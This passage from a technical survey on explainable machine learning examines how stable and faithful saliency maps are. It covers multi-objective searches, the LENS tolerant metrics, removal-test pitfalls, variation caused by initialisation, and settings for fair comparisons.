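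The paper describes its aim as explanation robustness, but it never tests whether attributions stay the same when an input changes slightly. Agreement between methods does not guarantee this, because all the methods can change together. In the two-neuron ReLU network from the first section, with a baseline at the origin, all three methods give the attribution $(0.05, 0)$ before the small input change and $(0, 0.05)$ after it, so all of the attribution moves from the first feature to the second.

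Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein also suggest that networks in the trade-off region may perform better on data from a different source, but they leave this for later work. Their test results are not encouraging, since both networks selected for agreement did worse on new houses from the same source.

### Evolving the explanation instead of the network

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced MOFAE in *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*. They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who worked on curvature penalties and noise training. MOFAE treats building a model that produces feature attributions as a learning problem with three objectives: high faithfulness, low sensitivity and low complexity.

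Sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes with the input, is a separate objective, so an evolutionary algorithm can keep and offer both a very stable explanation and a very faithful one. In experiments on eight datasets, Wang and colleagues report that their explanations were more faithful, less sensitive and less complex than those from six existing attribution methods. They also report a wider choice of trade-offs, so different users can receive different explanations.

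The network's own gradients do not change, and this limits what such a search can achieve. Suppose an explanation $e$ should stay close to the gradient $g$ at each of two nearby inputs, but should also change little between them. A simple way to balance the two aims is to minimise

$$\|e_1-g_1\|^2+\|e_2-g_2\|^2+\lambda\,\|e_1-e_2\|^2.$$

The solution keeps the average of the two gradients and divides the difference between them by $1+2\lambda$. In the two-neuron ReLU example, the gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the explanations become $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$. This reduces the angle between the explanations from 90 to 53 degrees, but each explanation now differs from its gradient by 0.25 in each feature. Training the network to be smoother avoids this trade-off because it moves the gradients themselves closer together.

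In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) also make the general point that faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity cannot all be at their best unless the function is linear. They compared MOFAE with their own method, which directly minimises a weighted sum of the chosen properties, on simple functions of three variables, such as polynomials and exponentials. MOFAE started from more than 100 existing explanations.

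MOFAE found good trade-offs for some functions but missed parts of the Pareto front for others. For a plain cubic and an exponential function, it missed the most robust explanations. For a cubic with interactions between the variables, some of its explanations were worse than necessary on both objectives. Adding complexity as a third objective left larger gaps. Tadesse and colleagues also object that the search returns a random collection of solutions, so a user cannot ask for a particular balance between objectives.

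These tests came from the developers of a competing method. Their measure of robustness is unusual because it compares the explanations for all pairs of inputs equally, however far apart the inputs are. A method would therefore score best by giving the same explanation for every input, whereas the stability of a saliency map concerns only nearby inputs.

### Searching over architectures

*Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) uses neural architecture search (NAS) to evolve the design of the network itself. Six numbers describe each design, which gives 15,625 possibilities. A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II combines and mutates these numbers, and gradient descent then trains each new design. The algorithm gives priority to candidates on the Pareto front and, when there are too many, keeps those that are well spread along it.

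The search optimizes for accuracy and "introspectability", which is the average difference between the network's internal activations for different classes. Introspectability has no direct connection to saliency maps, and the paper does not measure the stability of saliency maps, but its results show how a search with two objectives behaves. On CIFAR-10, a search for accuracy alone reached 87.7% accuracy and an introspectability of 0.33. With both objectives, the highest accuracy was 87.9% and the highest introspectability was 0.55, in different networks. The median accuracy of all candidates fell from 84.3% to 74.6% because the search also trained many inaccurate designs. Some candidates scored well on introspectability but classified no better than chance.

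Carmichael and colleagues also added introspectability to the training loss as a penalty, but this slowed training by several orders of magnitude, so searching over designs was more practical. They got the best results by applying the penalty only to designs that the search had already placed on the Pareto front, which raised introspectability to 0.65 with almost the same maximum accuracy.

### The cost of many candidates

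Penalties on saliency maps take much less computing time, which reverses the comparison. An ordinary CIFAR-10 training run took Ismail and colleagues 47 minutes, and Mehrpanah and colleagues report that an explicit curvature penalty makes training take about four times as long. The table combines these figures with the time SAFARI needs to grade a network on 100 images, which is about 76 minutes for gradient × input maps. It does not adjust for differences in hardware.

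| Approach | Networks trained | Training | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with a curvature penalty | 1 | 3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Five strengths of the penalty | 5 | 16 hours | 6 hours |
| Search over 60 settings, two runs each | 120 | 94 hours | 152 hours |

The search takes about eleven times as long as trying five penalty strengths, and grading takes up most of that time. A gradient-based attack would make grading much faster for differentiable maps. Candidates can also train in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

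A small search may still be worthwhile, because networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in stability. Among the ordinary MNIST networks that Ivankay and colleagues trained from seven kinds of random initialisation, the most stable had three times the top-$k$ intersection of the least stable. Training all seven and keeping the most stable would achieve that gain without a penalty or a loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues already selected their final R2ET models by stability.

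Selection also biases the stability score upward, because the best score out of 120 candidates is likely to be due partly to luck. This bias grows with the number of candidates compared. A fair estimate requires retesting the chosen network on images not used in the search, preferably with a different attack.

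## Whether higher stability means a better explanation

All these training methods aim to make saliency maps change less, but a map that never changes would score better on stability than any of them. For example, a tool that highlights the same circle in the middle of every picture, regardless of the network, has a top-$k$ intersection under attack of 100% and an attribution sensitivity of 0, but a user learns nothing from it about the picture or the network.

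An edge detector is a less obvious case because its maps vary between pictures and look sensible. It outlines the objects in a picture, and a small change to the picture barely alters the map, but it never uses the network. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) therefore treats sensitivity to the network's weights as a necessary condition for faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects the features the network uses. A method that meets this condition may still be unfaithful. The paper also lists giving similar explanations for similar inputs as a condition, so stability is one requirement among several.

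### Scores that punish harmless shifts

If every highlighted pixel moves one place to the right, the heat map looks the same to a viewer, but top-$k$ intersection can fall to zero. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that such scores make maps seem more fragile than they are. Their alternative, LENS (short for "locality-sensitive"), also counts near misses. Let $S$ be the top $k$ pixels of the original map, $T$ the top $k$ after the image changes, and $N_w$ a set of pixels together with all neighbours up to $w$ rows and columns away. Then

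$$\text{precision}=\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k}.$$

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. Recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original top pixel nearby. In this grid, O marks the original top three pixels, A the top three after one change to the image, and B the top three after a different change.

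| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | · | · | · | · | B |
| Row 2 | · | O | A | · | · |
| Row 3 | · | O | A, B | · | · |
| Row 4 | · | O | A | · | · |
| Row 5 | · | · | · | · | B |

Top-3 intersection is zero for both changes. With $w=1$, change A has 100% precision and recall, which seems right for a shift of one pixel. Change B puts two of the three top pixels in distant corners, and its recall is only 33%. Precision alone would not show this, because change B's middle pixel touches all three original ones and keeps precision at 100%.

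Kamath and colleagues retrained the networks from the 2019 Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR) experiments and ran the top-$k$ attack on the networks' integrated-gradients maps. The table uses $w=2$ for Flower and $w=1$ for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 46% | 94% | 62% |
| | Adversarial | 54% | 97% | 61% |
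| | IG-SUM-NORM | 64% | 97% | 78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 38% | 94% | 91% |
| | Adversarial | 74% | 97% | 96% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 70% | 97% | 96% |
| Flower | Ordinary | 18% | 51% | 41% |
| | Adversarial | 59% | 92% | 84% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 62% | 93% | 87% |

On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training scores 36 points higher than ordinary training on the strict measure but only 3 to 5 points higher on the tolerant ones, so most of its apparent benefit there came from preventing small shifts in the highlights. On Flower, the lead stays at about 40 points on every measure, which means the attack moved the ordinary network's highlights elsewhere. On MNIST, adversarial training does not improve recall.

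The strict column also undermines an earlier result. In 2019, IG-SUM-NORM's largest lead over adversarial training was on Fashion-MNIST, 72% to 46%. In the networks retrained with the same architecture and attack settings, adversarial training is 4 points ahead.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues added random noise to the images and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. For integrated gradients, the ordinary network scored higher on top-$k$ intersection (26% to 19%), but the adversarially trained one scored higher on recall with $w=3$ (73% to 71%) and on precision (80% to 71%). For input gradients, the ordinary network scored higher on all three measures. They conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets, but their ImageNet comparison did not include an attack, so the advantage might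 still exist under one.

### The case for strict measures

LENS precision and recall are never lower than top-$k$ intersection, because tolerance can only raise a score. Both reach 100% once the window is large enough, so a higher score is not in itself evidence of a stable map.

The agreement expected by chance rises too. If 100 top pixels lay at random in a 28×28 image, their 3×3 neighbourhoods would cover about 70% of it. An unrelated map would therefore score about 70% on precision, compared with 13% on top-$k$ intersection. For 1,000 pixels in a 227×227 image with 7×7 neighbourhoods, the figures are about 61% and 2%. The top pixels in real maps are more clustered, which lowers the agreement expected by chance, but the ordinary network's 51% precision on Flower may still be little better than chance.

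Kamath and colleagues also propose a variant that spreads out the top pixels by allowing no two in the same neighbourhood. For integrated gradients on an attacked ImageNet network, top-$k$ intersection was 5%, recall was 28%, and recall with spread-out pixels was 73%. Spread-out neighbourhoods cover more of the image because they overlap less, which further raises agreement by chance.

The attack in these tests targets the strict measure. The team also tried a version that targets LENS precision, but it was weaker than the original even when judged by LENS precision. They conclude that attacking tolerant measures may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a good attack, high LENS scores may partly reflect the weakness of the current ones.

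They also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after a perturbation. About 70% of answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-$k$ intersection. However, the count for LENS includes answers that the two maps were different but both related to the image, so the survey shows only that altered maps often look acceptable.

Some uses need exact positions. A three-pixel shift matters if a lesion is six pixels wide, and in a table of customer data, "income" and "age" aren't related just because their columns are adjacent. Publishing strict and tolerant scores together, each with its chance level, would let readers see how much of the change in an explanation comes from small shifts.

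### How removal tests work and mislead

Checking faithfulness is harder than checking stability because nobody knows the correct map. The usual removal test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and treats a steep fall in the network's output as a sign of a faithful map. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, describe several ways this can go wrong:

- Black replacement pixels may change nothing if the background is already black.
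- Removing only a few pixels at a time can act like an adversarial attack.
- After many removals, the picture no longer resembles anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange.

Testing faithfulness by removing pixels can also mislead when comparing two networks. For example, suppose two linear models each output 1, and three pixels contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in the second. If each model's map shows exactly these contributions, both maps are perfect. But removing the pixels from largest to smallest contribution lowers the first output to 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the second to 0.6, 0.25 and 0, so the second map appears less faithful. Training that concentrates a network's output on fewer pixels can therefore look like an improvement in faithfulness.

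*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* rejected perturbation-based tests as unsuitable for adversarially trained networks and judged saliency maps by eye instead. *EvalAttAI* (2023) compared ordinary and robust networks with a deletion test and an insertion test, which restores pixels to a blank image in order of their scores. The two tests gave contradictory results. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions depending on the task and model.

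### A smoothed map or a smoother network

Making an explanation more stable can make it less faithful. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model gives robust explanations without this trade-off. For other models, smoothing makes explanations more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting tests on six explanation methods.

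The two-neuron example shows why it matters whether the map or the network becomes smoother. At $(0.05,-0.05)$, SmoothGrad gives the ReLU network a map of about $(0.61, 0.39)$. This map is unfaithful to the network here, because raising the second feature by 0.01 does not change the output. The softplus network with β = 10 has almost the same map, $(0.62, 0.38)$, and the same step raises its output by about 0.004, so the map is faithful to that network.

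Training for stability therefore need not make saliency maps less faithful, but the maps are faithful to the retrained network rather than the original. This is fine if the retrained network is the one that will be used. But an auditor who retrains a bank's credit model to get more stable maps learns about the retrained model, not the one the bank used to turn customers down.

A faithful map can also reveal that the new network relies on the wrong features. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods that guide a network away from shortcuts. One method made the network's predictions more robust to changes in the shortcut but lowered the fidelity of its maps. According to the paper, high fidelity would not prove that a model uses the intended evidence. The robustness results concern only predictions, so they do not show how fidelity relates to map stability.

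### How much stability to aim for

Stability and faithfulness do not always conflict. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that SmoothGrad reduced the maximum sensitivity of input-gradient maps from 1.45 to 0.74 and improved a removal score from 5.91 to 5.17, where lower is better. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found that smoothed explanations were better than plain gradients in some settings and worse in others. They also found that smoothing protects mainly against additive attacks, and that attacks combining additive changes with other kinds can still manipulate the maps.

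*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) helps explain the mixed results. If an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, the difference between their sensitivities is a lower bound on the explanation's worst-case infidelity around an input. Reducing that difference can improve both stability and faithfulness. Once the explanation is no more sensitive than the model, the bound is no longer a reason to smooth it further.

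*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. This is plausible when the instability is noise from the explanation method, but the fixed circle shows that robustness alone does not make an explanation faithful.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test for explanations written in words. The test adds more and more noise to the input and checks whether the explanation and the prediction become unstable at similar noise levels. An explanation fails if it stays the same while the prediction becomes unstable. For saliency maps, this suggests that a better target would be a map that changes as much as the network's behaviour does.

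### Different maps after retraining

A saliency map can be perfectly stable for one network and still change when the network is retrained. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in the data. The models $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ then make identical predictions. Each has a constant input gradient, so a curvature penalty would be zero for both, but the gradient is $(1,0)$ for the first model and $(0,1)$ for the second.

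Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this variation by training 30 networks from different random initial weights. For each image, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it to get a signal-to-noise ratio $r$. Maps from two separately trained networks should have a cosine similarity of roughly $r^2/(1+r^2)$, because they share only the average. The last column applies this formula to the published ratios for ResNet-18 on Imagenette.

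| Map | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

A similarity of 0.26 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, although the networks had nearly the same accuracy (87.4% to 89.1%). Only Grad-CAM had more signal than noise, and its maps are much coarser.

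In a separate comparison, starting all the networks from the same initial weights raised the ratio for input gradients only from 0.69 to 0.83. Much of the variation therefore comes from the random choice of training batches. Softplus, which works well against input changes, made no clear difference. Wider networks varied less and deeper ones more.

Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5-fold, but it requires 30 training runs, and the averaged map doesn't describe any single network. The averaged map suits a researcher who wants to know which tissue features predict a tumour's growth. Someone auditing one network needs that network's own map, which may differ from the others because networks can rely on different features. Woerl and colleagues also say that the variation does not make the maps wrong, though some must be incomplete.

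All of these networks had ordinary training. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, the maps of skin-lesion networks also varied with the random seed. Those networks started from the same kind of pretrained weights, and the seed affected the order of the batches. The paper gives no measurements and does not specify whether the skin-lesion networks had adversarial training.

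The maps of adversarially trained networks depend on the strength of the attack used in training. When one network was trained with a weak attack, its maps mainly highlighted hairs on the skin. With stronger attacks, the highlights moved to the lesion, and with the strongest, the maps became noisy. The attack strength that gave the clearest map differed from image to image.

Adversarial training may still reduce variation between training runs, as it did in the retraining test by Gong and colleagues. Developers of other stability methods rarely run such a test.

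### Settings that change the winner

The evaluator's choices can change which explanation method scores best, even when the network and maps are fixed. Wickstrøm and colleagues ran the removal test on three explanation methods for an MNIST network. When uniform noise replaced the removed pixels, the input gradient scored best (20.2, against 23.9 for KernelSHAP and 25.2 for layer-wise relevance propagation; lower is better). When blurring was used instead, layer-wise relevance propagation moved from last to first, with a score of 19.3.

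They then searched 18 combinations of common settings, varying the replacement for removed pixels, the number removed per step and whether to normalise the scores. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, the input gradient stayed first in all three searches, but some settings made its lead very small.

They suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. This takes more computation, and the evaluator still has to decide which settings are reasonable. The experiments compared explanation methods and not training methods, and the team leaves stability scores for future work. But stability tests also have many settings, including the size of the perturbation, the number of attack steps and $k$, so a fair comparison of training methods should fix the following in advance:

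- **The attribution method.** In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, gap-only R2ET, full R2ET and ordinary training each come first on the Adult dataset for a different kind of map.
- **The images and the attack.** Every network should face the same correctly classified images, the same perturbation bound and the same search effort.
- **The network and its accuracy.** Architecture and pretraining should match, and stability should be compared at similar accuracy, since a network at chance level can have very stable maps.
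- **The training runs.** Each method needs the same number of random seeds and the same effort in tuning its settings, including the learning rate.
- **The faithfulness test.** The replacement, the step size and the normalisation should be the same for every network, and the comparison should use relative drops in output.

Two controls would take little extra work. Scoring a fixed map, one that is the same for every input, shows how high a stability score can be when the map carries no information. Running the same attribution method on an untrained network shows how much of the map comes from the image and the architecture alone.
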